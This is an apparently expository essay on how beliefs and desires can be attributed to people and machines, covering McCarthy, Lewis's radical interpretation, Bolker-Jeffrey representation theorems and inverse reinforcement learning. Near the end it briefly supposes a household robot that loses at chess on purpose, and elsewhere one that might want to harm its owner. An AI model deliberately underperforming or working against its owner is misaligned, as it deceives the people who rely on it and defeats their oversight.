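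Like a very short message, the thermostat can be interpreted in more than one way. Its behaviour also fits an assignment on which, at 18.5 degrees, it believes that the room is too hot and that furnaces cool rooms. On this assignment, it turns the furnace on because it wants the room to be OK. McCarthy's second criterion counts against this assignment, because a reading of 18.5 is hardly an observation that the room is too hot. But good assignments may include false beliefs, so ruling this one out takes some judgement.

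For a more complicated machine, a calculation like Shapiro's would need to start from the number of possible assignments, but people could invent assignments without limit. In his 1990 notes, McCarthy suggests a reply based on the work of the mathematicians Kolmogorov and Chaitin, who measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The idea seems to be that only assignments with a fairly short description should count. For example, there are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions that are 1,000 bits long, and a long enough record of behaviour might rule out nearly all of them. McCarthy thinks a second predictive interpretation of a complex set of beliefs is less likely than dying because all the oxygen molecules have moved away from your lungs.

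The criterion of economy matters here because an interpreter with too much freedom can find anything. Shapiro describes a scholar who believes that Shakespeare and the poet Henry Constable hid each other's names in their sonnets. She picks some letters from a line and rearranges them to spell "Henry Constable", a method that can produce almost any message. An interpreter who invents a new desire for everything a machine does makes the same mistake.

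But the cipher calculation also assumes that a wrong key turns the message into more or less random letters. A rival assignment of beliefs needn't be random. An interpreter can start with a good assignment, change one belief, and then change another belief or a desire so that the predicted actions stay the same. The thermostat that thinks furnaces cool rooms is an example. More behaviour of the same kind doesn't rule out such rivals. A thousand more CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right would be like intercepting the same message a thousand times. The cipher comparison therefore gives good reason to doubt that an unrelated assignment will fit by chance, but little reason to expect that only one assignment will fit. Later proofs show that even all of a system's choices can fit more than one.

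Facts about the mechanism can sometimes settle which interpretation is better when behaviour can't. In his notes, McCarthy discusses whether a frog's eye signals insects or just dark objects. He suggests that "dark object" is the better interpretation if the frog's brain rejects some of the dark spots that the eye passes on.

McCarthy also argues for near-uniqueness by saying that if radically different assignments were equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what our acquaintances believe. However, we might not notice an ambiguity that didn't affect their behavior. He concedes in his notes that two people can use a word differently for a long time without finding out, although he thinks this is rare among adults.

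McCarthy also considers a hypothetical machine that is programmed to store sentences about the world and reason from them. Under a good definition of belief, the machine should count as believing those sentences. McCarthy writes that he would be somewhat embarrassed if an entirely different set fit his own definition equally well.

### Approximate theories

McCarthy also thinks that some concepts have a meaning only within a theory that leaves out most of the world, and that nobody can make them more precise than the theory allows. He calls this defining a concept relative to an approximate theory. In one of his examples, a ski instructor says that a student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another blames the way the student distributed his weight. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree without imagining a whole alternative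 world because they share a theory of skiing in which one can change the position of a skier's knees and leave everything else the same.

McCarthy gives a small mathematical example. Suppose u = f(x,y,z), with f(1,1,1) = 3 and f(2,1,1) = 5. If x, y and z are all 1, then u is 3. Within the theory, it is true that if x were 2, u would be 5, because "if x were 2" means changing x and keeping y and z fixed. In the real world, raising x to 2 might also raise y to 3, and then u might not be 5.

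The same applies to "The robot wouldn't have gone to the shop if it hadn't believed that the jar was empty". In a belief-desire theory, we remove that belief and whatever the robot inferred from it, and keep the rest. It is less clear what to change in the robot's memory. If an engineer deletes only "the jar is empty" from list A, the robot may still go to the shop, because its program has already added "if the robot goes to the shop, Blanca has coffee". The claim has a clear meaning in the belief-desire theory, even though several memory states could count as the same robot without the belief and no single one corresponds to the claim.

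An approximate theory also applies only in certain conditions. McCarthy's notes compare it with the data sheet for a flip-flop, an electronic part that stores one bit. The sheet specifies what the part will do if the voltage is right and the inputs hold steady at the proper times. Otherwise, the manufacturer promises nothing. Similarly, we can predict a system's behavior from its beliefs and desires only while its state and inputs are suitable.

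A statement can be definitely true even if it uses an approximate concept. In *Approximate Objects and Approximate Theories*, McCarthy points out that people definitely climbed Mount Everest in 1953, although nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to the mountain. In his draft *Ascriptionism* (1983), he concludes that researchers should study the central cases of belief and stop looking for a definition that settles every borderline case. This is sensible advice about people and dogs, but it is less helpful when the question is whether a new kind of machine is a central case.

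### Why attribute beliefs to a program you can read?

An engineer with the complete listing of a program can in principle work out what it will do in any situation without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy argues that she may still need to attribute some, because the listing doesn't show the program's current state and a simulation may be a billion times too slow. She may also lack the information about the program's surroundings that a simulation would need.

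One of McCarthy's examples is a time-sharing system, a program that divides a computer's time among many users. A user complains that the system won't run his job. Perhaps it believes that he has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often test these explanations with little knowledge of the code. McCarthy uses beliefs in a similar way to diagnose a fault in his own heating system.

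Attributions can also support general claims that no finite number of simulations could establish, for example that nothing you say will convince a certain system that 2 + 2 = 5. McCarthy objects to Dennett's emphasis on prediction for this reason, since someone could predict the paths of the planets perfectly and still not know that energy is conserved.

McCarthy sets one of his examples in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. All other cells are off at the next step. Large patterns can work as computers, and McCarthy imagines robots made of such patterns. These robots could know every law of their world and exactly how it began.

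The robots still couldn't calculate what the others were about to do, because each robot's simulation would run inside the world it was simulating and would always lag behind. No shortcut could work in every case either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Some other simplified description might work as well, but the example shows that knowing all the laws and the whole starting state is not enough to predict what the others will do.

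These are all reasons why someone with limited time and information needs to attribute beliefs, as McCarthy recognises. They don't show that the attributions are true. In 1979 he distinguished between an attribution being legitimate, if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and being useful, if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. *Ascriptionism* drops this distinction and holds that things have beliefs only in the sense that it can be useful to attribute beliefs to them. That makes it hard to say what a robot believes without asking who is observing it and why. The earlier definition is better in this respect, because β(W,M,B) depends on the world, the machine and the assignment, not on an observer.

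## What decides which beliefs and desires a system has?

Five years before McCarthy asked what makes an assignment of beliefs good, David Lewis asked what makes one correct for a person. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines a man called Karl about whom we know every physical fact. We know the mass and charge of each particle in his body, how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. The problem of radical interpretation is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, what he wants, and what his words mean.

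Lewis asks how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires, not how anyone could find them out. Similarly, the rules of football and the events on the pitch determine the score of a match, even if everyone has lost count. Nobody will ever be in the position of the all-knowing investigator, who is only a vivid way of putting the question.

Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls would have the same beliefs. If the physical facts leave some of Karl's beliefs open, nothing else settles them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that the physical facts leave a great deal open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's example of a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". One is never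 present without the other, so the speaker's later answers fit both translations. Quine concluded that there is no right answer for the translator to discover.

Lewis accepted that the meanings of single words may be unsettled, but he did not accept this for beliefs and desires. If someone proved that two different assignments could perfectly satisfy every known principle, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. No proof could refute a view defended this way, so its plausibility depends largely on whether the extra principles really belong to everyday psychology.

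### Contents as labels for inner states

Two of the principles that Lewis proposed in 1974 deal directly with beliefs and desires. According to the principle of charity, an interpreter should describe the subject, Karl, as believing and wanting what he ought to, which is roughly what we would believe and want given his evidence and upbringing. If Karl has only ever seen white swans, charity favours attributing to him the mistaken belief that all swans are white. According to the rationalisation principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

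Lewis thought of beliefs and desires as inner states that cause behaviour. These principles describe the typical causes and effects of a state with a certain content. So on Lewis's view, the puppet that a Martian controls by radio has no beliefs, even though it behaves as sensibly as Blanca. Many readers have concluded that, for Lewis, having a belief is just being open to interpretation by the principles. Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that they are mistaken, and reconstructs Lewis's view from a dozen or so articles and many letters.

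Lewis preferred to assign content to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires at once, because everyday psychology doesn't specify how that system divides into separate beliefs.

On this view, we use contents as labels for where a state lies in a network of causes and effects. Elliott explains this with Lewis's comparison to temperature. Temperatures are ordered from colder to hotter, and we assign them numbers in the same order. We use the number 40 to keep track of how hot bathwater is, but the bathwater doesn't represent that number. Similarly, if one total state normally causes more coffee-seeking than another, then all else being equal, we give it a content on which having coffee matters more.

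The same bath is at 40 degrees Celsius and 104 degrees Fahrenheit because the two scales differ in where they put zero and how big they make a degree. Elliott suggests that the contents of beliefs and desires also need some extra fixed points. But the two temperatures don't conflict, whereas it matters a great deal whether a household robot wants to please Blanca or poison her, so whatever selects one assignment of beliefs and desires over another has to be more than a convention.

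The labels also differ from our ordinary descriptions of belief. Suppose Karl sees someone sneaking through the shadows and can't tell that it is Bernard. The label that best predicts what Karl will do is that the person in front of him is sneaking. We may still say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking, because Bernard is the person he sees. Lewis thought ordinary attributions often mix a state's role with facts about the believer's surroundings in this way. Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth can therefore have the same label, even if we say that only Oscar has beliefs about H₂O.

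### From a bus to a raised hand

Lewis's "principles of fit" connect contents with causes and effects. They cover four causal links. Suppose Blanca is standing at a bus stop late at night and wants to go home.

1. A bus comes round the corner and causes a state in her. If buses typically cause that state, it is a good candidate for the visual experience of a bus.
2. The experience changes her beliefs. She now believes that a bus is coming, and she stops suspecting that she has missed the last one.
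3. Her beliefs and desires together cause an intention to raise her hand. If we interpret her as thinking that this is a good way to get home, then her system of beliefs and desires had better typically cause that intention.
4. The intention causes her hand to go up.

The interpretation of each state depends on the others. If the state that buses cause in Blanca typically led her to open an umbrella and grumble about the weather, it would be a poor candidate for the experience of a bus. Some critics object that Lewis needs a separate theory of what people experience before he can determine what they believe. Elliott replies that one theory determines both, using what happens to people and what they do.

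Lewis also gives a mathematical version, which he admits is oversimplified. An assignment consists of a probability for each way the world might be and a number for how desirable that would be. By the standard rule, new evidence e changes the probability of a claim h to P(h and e) ÷ P(e). The assignment fits a person if, whatever evidence she received, she would do whatever then had the highest expected value.

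For example, suppose an assignment gives Blanca a probability of 5 per cent that a bus is about to arrive. Catching it has a value of 10 to her, taking her hand out of her warm pocket has a value of −1, and the driver will stop only if she signals. If p is her probability that a bus is coming, raising her hand has an expected value of 10p − 1, and keeping it in her pocket has a value of 0. She expects to see headlights in 90 per cent of cases where a bus is coming and in 10 per cent of the others. If headlights appear, p rises to (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 0.32. If the road stays empty, p falls to (0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.006.

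| What Blanca sees | Probability of a bus | Expected value of raising her hand | What she should do if the assignment fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty road | 0.006 | −0.9 | Keep it in her pocket |
| Headlights | 0.32 | 2.2 | Raise it |
| A notice that the last bus has gone | 0 | −1 | Keep it in her pocket |

The assignment fits only if Blanca would behave as all three rows predict, whether or not anyone ever puts up a notice. In Elliott's example, Karl may be afraid of clowns because he would run if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, even though the circus never comes to town. An interpretation based only on the evidence Karl has had and what he has done would miss this fear.

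### Ruling out perverse assignments

Principles of fit still allow far too many assignments. An interpreter could say that Blanca wants to stay out all night and believes that this bus will never take her home, then adjust her other beliefs and desires to match. Lewis therefore adds what he calls principles of humanity, which favour some contents over others. They are a development of the earlier principle of charity and serve mainly to choose between assignments that fit equally well.

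Elliott distinguishes three kinds of constraint on interpretation. The first limits what people can want for its own sake. Tastes vary, but we couldn't make sense of a basic craving for a saucer of mud. The second limits what people find plausible before they have any evidence. If all the emeralds examined so far have been green, it would be perverse to interpret someone as expecting all the rest to be blue. The third excludes contents that are too contrived, such as a basic desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, in which case to live for an even number of weeks.

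These principles are plausible for people, but their implications for machines are less clear. Elliott notes that the basic values in the principle of charity are presumably common to humans, and that Lewis would doubtless have allowed Martians different ones. Lewis holds that we should attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life. If developers had spent years rewarding a robot for collecting saucers of mud, a basic desire for mud would seem less strange. But training is an uncertain guide to desires, as the CoinRun experiment showed.

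Lewis accepted that the principles may conflict, so that no assignment satisfies them all and several compromises are equally good. He suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example, in which case what the thief wants is indeterminate. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) offers two ways of talking about such a person. We can cautiously attribute only what all the best assignments agree on, as in McCarthy's intersection rule, or more daringly attribute everything that any of them includes. The first option is better for a machine whose owners want to know what it will do, because the second could credit the household robot with wanting both to please Blanca and to harm her.

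### How rational does a believer have to be?

In the bus example, Blanca seems to calculate probabilities in her head. Lewis thought this kind of mathematics describes an ideal that people only roughly approach, because meeting it would take enormous amounts of memory and calculation. Everyday psychology allows for this, since we expect people to make sense most of the time but also to forget things, think wishfully and overlook what follows from their own beliefs.

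Suppose Blanca agrees to have lunch with her sister at one o'clock on Tuesday, although she has already booked the dentist for the same time. The best interpretation makes her about as rational as we expect people to be. It is much more natural to say that she forgot to put two beliefs together than to make her as rational as possible by inventing a reason, such as a secret wish to annoy her sister. Elliott finds that critics often describe Lewis as choosing whichever interpretation makes a person most rational, and points out that Lewis warned against interpretations that make people too rational.

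A machine can therefore make many mistakes and still have beliefs. But Lewis thinks that if the states in a story constantly break the principles of everyday psychology, it stops making sense to call them beliefs.

### Judging a state by its kind

Someone with total paralysis may be in pain without wincing, groaning or doing anything else that pain normally causes. If we considered only that person, we would find no inner state with the effects of pain. Lewis therefore identifies a state by the role it typically plays in creatures of the same kind.

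Lewis compares this with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this type. Suppose a manufacturing fault gives the state quite different effects in one 58C. Lewis says that when the faulty calculator is in that state, it still has that number in register 17. In the same way, Karl might believe that he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in other people, even if it plays a different role in him.

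Lewis's approach requires some way of choosing the right population for an individual. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, discusses four criteria from Lewis's work on pain: the population is humankind, the individual belongs to it, the individual is not exceptional in it, and it is a natural kind, such as a species. For an ordinary person, humankind meets all four. A robot belongs to the population of similarly designed robots and is typical of it, but that population is neither humankind nor a natural kind. Humankind meets those two criteria but doesn't include the robot, so each population meets two of the four, and counting criteria doesn't decide between them.

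Alward argues that giving the criteria different weights won't help. Choosing the robots requires being typical to count for more than being human. The reverse is needed to choose humankind for a man whose pain state plays a role that is odd for humans but normal in the wider group of species to which humans belong. Lewis could avoid this conflict by making membership a requirement. Humankind would then not be a candidate for the robot, which isn't human, so typicality would no longer have to count for more.

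We still have to choose between wider and narrower kinds of machine. We could group a trained language model with its exact copies, with networks that developers trained in the same way from different random starting weights, or with language models in general. The copies are like the 58Cs. If a damaged file changes the role of a pattern of activations in one copy, we could still interpret the pattern by what it does in the others. The wider kinds are less useful here because training runs from different random weights can give the same pattern of numbers quite different roles.

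Lewis says that if Karl were unique, it would be right to interpret him on his own. He allows that human brains may differ so much that the relevant kind contains only Karl and some of the ways he might have been. By that standard, the kind for a unique, unprecedented machine would consist of that machine at different times and in different circumstances, together with slightly different versions of it. One odd response could still be an exception, but if the machine always responded oddly, nobody could explain this by calling it a faulty example of something that normally works.

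Relying on what is typical also raises a technical problem. In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Elliott imagines six mice with five neurons each. The mice have five, four, three, two, one and zero neurons of type a, respectively, and the rest of their neurons are of type b. The three mice with mostly type-a neurons behave one way, and the other three behave another way. It seems obvious that the first three are in one mental state and the other three are in another.

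But if we allow one exception per state, we could exchange the third mouse with the sixth, and each group would still contain two mice that behave normally for that group and one that doesn't. We could make a similar exchange for any mouse, so nothing determines which state any of them is in. With millions of people, a single exception matters even less. Elliott considers choosing the grouping with the fewest exceptions, but that would rule out the unusual people whom Lewis wanted to include. Preferring natural groupings, such as "mostly type a", works for the mice. It would work for people or machines only if their insides divided up as neatly and someone could explain what makes a grouping natural.

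### Starting from inner representations

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists start instead from representations inside the mind, which they often take to be structured like sentences. One theory explains how a representation gets its content, and another explains how the system's use of it makes it a belief or a desire. In the robot with two lists, for example, the sentence "the jar is empty" would have the same content on either list, but it would be a belief on list A and a desire on list B.

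There are several competing theories of what gives beliefs and desires their content. According to informational theories, a representation is about whatever it carries information about. If a memory cell in a robot is nearly always on when the jar is empty and nearly always off when it isn't, the cell carries the information that the jar is empty. A representation can also carry information about something that didn't cause it. A falling barometer carries information about a coming storm because low pressure affects the barometer first and brings the storm later.

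According to causal theories, a representation is about whatever causes it in the right way. The version that Margolis and Laurence discuss requires a lawful connection between the representation and a property, such as being a dog. It is hard to say which causes count, since a horse in poor light can cause the same state as a dog. Jerry Fodor answered that horses cause the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, horses would stop too, but if horses stopped, dogs would still cause it.

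On structural theories, a set of representations is about certain things because the relations among the representations match the relations among the things, as on a map. The coarse layout that probes recovered from the maze-solving language model is a possible example. But the same representations can match many sets of things. Three marks in a row match any three towns in a row, so something else, such as what causes the marks or how they are used, has to determine which towns they represent. On historical theories, what representations are about depends instead on how they came to be there.

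All these theories explain what a belief does partly by its content. Lewis instead thinks we choose the content to record what the state does. His view also doesn't need a separate representation for each belief. Besides the street map of Melbourne, he mentions a hologram of such a map. If the hologram breaks, each fragment still shows the arrangement of the suburbs, though blurred.

Margolis and Laurence reply that Lewis assumes what he needs to prove. If causes outside the head help to fix content, principles of rationality don't have to. They also point out that many mental processes are neither rational nor irrational. For example, it would be strange to ask whether Blanca recognises her sister's face rationally. This is a fair point about perception, but it doesn't affect what Lewis says about the steps from belief and desire to action, which is where the two accounts conflict.

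### Disagreements about the same machine

The two pictures often give the same answer. On both, the robot with two lists can count as representing the jar as empty, but whether it believes this depends on how it uses the information. They give different answers when a machine's surroundings change, when its states have no separate parts, or when it uses accurate information badly.

Suppose engineers run the household robot's program in a simulated house before putting it into a real one. In the simulation, none of the program's input comes from real coffee. On a simple causal theory, its states there are about patterns in the simulator's memory, and only the program in the real house has beliefs about coffee. On Lewis's view, the states of both copies have the same basic content, roughly that the jar in front of them is empty. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy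 the most explicit and well-developed one he knows of that starts from what is inside the thinker.

Defenders of representations can reduce this difference. Margolis and Laurence point out that Fodor's theory gives Swampman the same contents as the man he replaced, because the same lawful connections hold for both. For the same reason, the simulated robot might have the same contents as a robot in the real house. They also suggest that duplicates may share only a disposition, since each would have the other's contents if it had the other's surroundings. But Lewis's view has the advantage if the robot moves smoothly from the simulation to the real house, because the content that stays the same then does more to explain its behaviour than the content that changes.

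Suppose an engineer finds that a robot works like the hologram. Its total state leads it to fetch coffee, answer questions and change its plans sensibly, but no part of that state corresponds to the jar being empty. A strict defender of inner sentences would have to deny that the robot believes the jar is empty, because it has no inner sentence with that content. Lewis could say that the robot believes it, since the total state has the right causes and effects. His answer seems better, because we would not stop attributing beliefs to Blanca if neuroscientists found that her brain worked this way.

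Suppose a factory makes a line of robots whose cameras write accurate sentences into memory, but whose other programs combine the sentences at random. The robots record that the jar is empty and then water the carpet. On a causal or informational theory, the sentence still means that the jar is empty. If only one robot were like this, Lewis could treat it as a faulty member of a sensible kind and say that it has beliefs. But since the whole line is like this, no state typically plays the role of a belief, so he would have to say that none of the robots believes anything. A defender of inner representations could agree that the sentences are not beliefs, because the robots don't use them as beliefs, and still insist that they represent the jar correctly.

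## How much do all of a system's choices leave undecided?

Nobody will ever know everything a person or a machine would choose, including in situations that never arise. Even with that knowledge, an observer could find several incompatible attributions of belief and desire that fit all the choices. Mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly how far those attributions can differ.

### What a representation theorem proves

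A single choice rarely reveals a system's beliefs or its desires, because the choice depends on both together. A whole pattern of preferences reveals much more, and a representation theorem specifies how much.

A representation theorem starts from a person's preferences and a list of rules, or axioms. If her preferences obey the axioms, some set of numbers represents them. The numbers give each proposition a probability, for how strongly she believes it, and a utility, for how much she would like it to be true. They represent her preferences if she prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. A second result usually specifies which other numbers would represent her preferences equally well.

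The version that interested both Lewis and Davidson comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Bolker sets out the theorem in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences between propositions. We can think of preferring X to Y as preferring the news that X is true to the news that Y is true.

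Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains the two most distinctive axioms. One is that the news "A or B" ranks between A and B. Suppose Blanca works freelance, and tomorrow's post will bring her a cheque, nothing or a bill. If she prefers a cheque to nothing, then "a cheque or nothing" should come between them. Its utility is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

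u(A or B) = [p(A)u(A) + p(B)u(B)] ÷ [p(A) + p(B)], where A and B can't both be true.

The other axiom concerns a test for whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose Blanca is indifferent between A and B, and C is better news than either. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B are equally probable. If she prefers "A or C", then A is less probable than B, because it pulls the average down less. The axiom requires the test for equal probability to give the same answer whichever C we use, provided she isn't indifferent between C and the other two.

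### Two Blancas with the same preferences

This test works only for propositions that Blanca likes equally. When she likes one more than another, her preferences may not determine which she thinks is more likely.

Suppose she gives the cheque, nothing and the bill probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and utilities of 1, 0 and −1. The news that one of the three will happen tells her nothing, and its utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0. Now choose a constant c and calculate new numbers for every proposition X:

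- p′(X) = p(X) × (1 + c·u(X))
- u′(X) = u(X) ÷ (1 + c·u(X))

The only condition on c is that 1 + c·u(X) is positive for every X. With c = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15, and the new utilities are 0.667, 0 and −2. We can call the woman with the original numbers even-handed Blanca and the one with the new numbers optimistic Blanca.

| News | Even-handed: probability | Even-handed: utility | Optimistic: probability | Optimistic: utility |
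|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque | 0.3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.667 |
| Cheque or nothing | 0.7 | 0.429 | 0.85 | 0.353 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cheque or bill | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing or bill | 0.7 | −0.429 | 0.55 | −0.545 |
| Bill | 0.3 | −1 | 0.15 | −2 |

Both women rank the seven pieces of news in the same order, with the same ties. But even-handed Blanca thinks getting nothing is more likely than getting a cheque, while optimistic Blanca thinks the reverse. Optimistic Blanca considers a bill half as likely as even-handed Blanca does and dreads it twice as much, so the two differences cancel out.

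This does not depend on the particular numbers. The new probabilities add up properly because p′(X) = p(X) + c·p(X)u(X), and both terms add up across mutually exclusive propositions. The order of preference stays the same because u ÷ (1 + c·u) increases whenever u does.

With only three outcomes, many other numbers would fit too. Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones without end, as "a cheque comes" divides into "a cheque comes before noon" and "a cheque comes later". Under that assumption, the formulas above give every alternative, apart from changes in the unit of utility. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that two different probability functions on such a set of propositions always disagree about at least one pair, either on which is likelier or on whether the two are equally likely. The dissertation *The Representation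 of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats this lack of uniqueness as a formal statement of how behaviour underdetermines belief and desire.

The freedom has limits. In this example c must lie between −1 and 1, so the probability of a cheque can be anything between 0 and 0.6. If c is 0.9, Blanca gives a cheque a probability of 0.57 and a bill only 0.03, but she dreads a bill 19 times as much as she would welcome a cheque. The probability of nothing is always 0.4, because the formula doesn't change the probability of anything with a utility of 0. It also multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor, so their order of likelihood never changes.

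Some changes to the numbers only change the scale. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that we could multiply every probability by nine and add one, so that 0.3 becomes 3.7, and adjust the formula for expected utility to match. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that such a scale can express the same beliefs. But changing the scale keeps equal numbers equal. Even-handed Blanca gives the cheque and the bill the same probability, and optimistic Blanca doesn't, so they have different beliefs.

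### Would bets settle it?

One natural suggestion is to offer Blanca a choice between £10 if a cheque comes and £10 if nothing comes. If she cares only about the chance of winning, even-handed Blanca will bet that nothing comes, and optimistic Blanca will bet that a cheque comes.

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on preferences of this kind, in which any consequence can depend on any event. Jeffrey designed his theory to avoid them, because many of the bets that theories like Savage's require are impossible. Broome's example is a gamble in which tomorrow's weather depends on the toss of a coin. To have a preference about this gamble, you would have to imagine that coins control the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what, but their preferences then determine their probabilities less precisely.

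Even if every bet were possible, its result would show what Blanca believes only if £10 were worth the same to her whatever the post brought. Suppose it is worth 10 units to even-handed Blanca in every case. To optimistic Blanca, it is worth 6.67 units on a day when she has just received a cheque, 10 on a day with no post, and 20 when she has a bill to pay. The expected values of the three bets are then the same for both women:

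- On a cheque: 0.3 × 10 = 0.45 × 6.67 = 3
- On nothing: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- On a bill: 0.3 × 10 = 0.15 × 20 = 3

So neither woman will bet on anything. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general version of this argument. If the value of a prize can vary with circumstances in any way, we can replace a person's probabilities with any others that give everything she considers possible a probability above zero, and her choices will still fit. We can therefore use bets to narrow down beliefs only if we assume something about desires.

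### A trilemma for interpreters

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, use these results against the claim that physical facts and principles of interpretation together fix what people believe. They take the strongest argument for that claim to run from a person's behaviour to her preferences, and from there to her beliefs and desires by way of a representation theorem. They argue that every existing theorem has at least one of three defects:

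1. **Underdetermination:** the theorem allows several incompatible sets of beliefs.
2. **Inapplicability:** its axioms are so demanding that no actual person comes close to satisfying them.
3. **Inaccessibility:** it relies on preferences or other attitudes that nobody could work out from the physical facts.

Jeffrey's theory has the first defect. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, a woman called Karla considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. They say that her preferences can't determine which she thinks is more likely, and that the same is true of almost any two logically independent propositions, unless she nearly rules them out or is nearly neutral about them.

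This is too strong. If Karla doesn't care where it snows, and the snow isn't a sign of anything else she cares about, the two propositions are equally desirable to her, and her preferences do determine which she thinks is more likely. The example works only if she would rather have snow in one city than the other. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are still right that a great deal remains undecided, as the two Blancas show.

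The probabilities in Jeffrey's theory are unique if we assume that there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for a person, because any c other than 0 would then make 1 + c·u negative somewhere. But it would be odd if having beliefs required having limitless desires.

Savage gets unique probabilities by assuming that people have preferences about "constant acts", which have the same consequence whatever happens. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she would need a preference about an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives another 200,000 years. Such an act seems impossible, and she may have no preference about it.

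Other theorists add further attitudes. James Joyce adds a basic relation of being more confident of one thing than another, but this assumes part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals. For example, a diner might prefer learning that there will be white wine if there is chicken to learning that there will be beer if there is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice would reveal which conditional she prefers.

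### Elliott's reply

Elliott answers that Lewis never based his theory on a representation theorem. The idea that preferences alone determine beliefs and desires came from mid-twentieth-century behaviourists, who were too impressed by theorems that were supposed to give unique numbers. Everyday psychology contains no such principle, so Lewis had no reason to adopt it.

Elliott also distinguishes a decision theory from the theorem about it. Bolker's theorem needs infinitely many propositions, but someone with preferences about only a few could fit Jeffrey's theory perfectly. So Lewis doesn't need Karl, the man in his version of the problem, to satisfy every axiom of a theorem, which answers the charge of inapplicability. Elliott's lesson from the theorems is the opposite of the one many philosophers have drawn, since the theorems generally give unique beliefs only under unrealistic conditions.

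Lewis also denies that we can simply infer preferences from choices. Suppose Karl is cycling along a path and another cyclist is coming towards him in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, but he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To find out whether he prefers carrying on to stopping, we might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. But he would have to discover that he couldn't, and he might then suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, and stop. His choice would reflect his new beliefs and mislead us about his present preferences. Lewis thinks the relevant question is how Karl would act on different evidence.

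This is a good defence of Lewis, but the extra evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose Blanca learns that no bill is coming. The probability of a cheque rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, for even-handed Blanca, and to 0.45 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.53, for optimistic Blanca. Both still prefer a cheque to nothing. If they update by the standard rule, their preferences will still match whatever they learn, because their new preferences depend only on how they already ranked the possibilities that remain.

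Lewis's principles of humanity can help here. If the post brought a cheque on 30 of the last 100 mornings, a bill on another 30 and nothing on the remaining 40, the even-handed beliefs are more reasonable. This seems the right way to choose, but a representation theorem can't make that choice alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, normative decision theory sets aside the questions of which beliefs are reasonable and which desires are appropriate.

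Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we can't use Karla's evidence this way until we know how she interprets it and what she believed beforehand. Elliott's earlier reply about experiences also applies here, since Lewis's view doesn't require us to settle any of these first. But Lewis only sketched the principles of humanity, so nobody can yet show how much they would settle.

### Inferring rewards

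Engineers meet a similar problem when they try to infer people's desires from their behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The program usually assumes that people choose the best action or make random mistakes, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. If a household robot loses every game of chess to Blanca, it may be trying to win but playing badly, or it may want to lose and play well enough to do so on purpose.

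Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They suppose that the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. The observer has to divide this policy into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns rewards into actions, including any biases. Suppose the agent is the robot that keeps Blanca supplied with coffee. At least four accounts fit its policy:

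- It wants Blanca to have coffee and always chooses the best action for that purpose.
- It wants her not to have coffee and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing and would behave in the same way whatever the rewards were.
- In each situation, it wants only to do the very thing it does.

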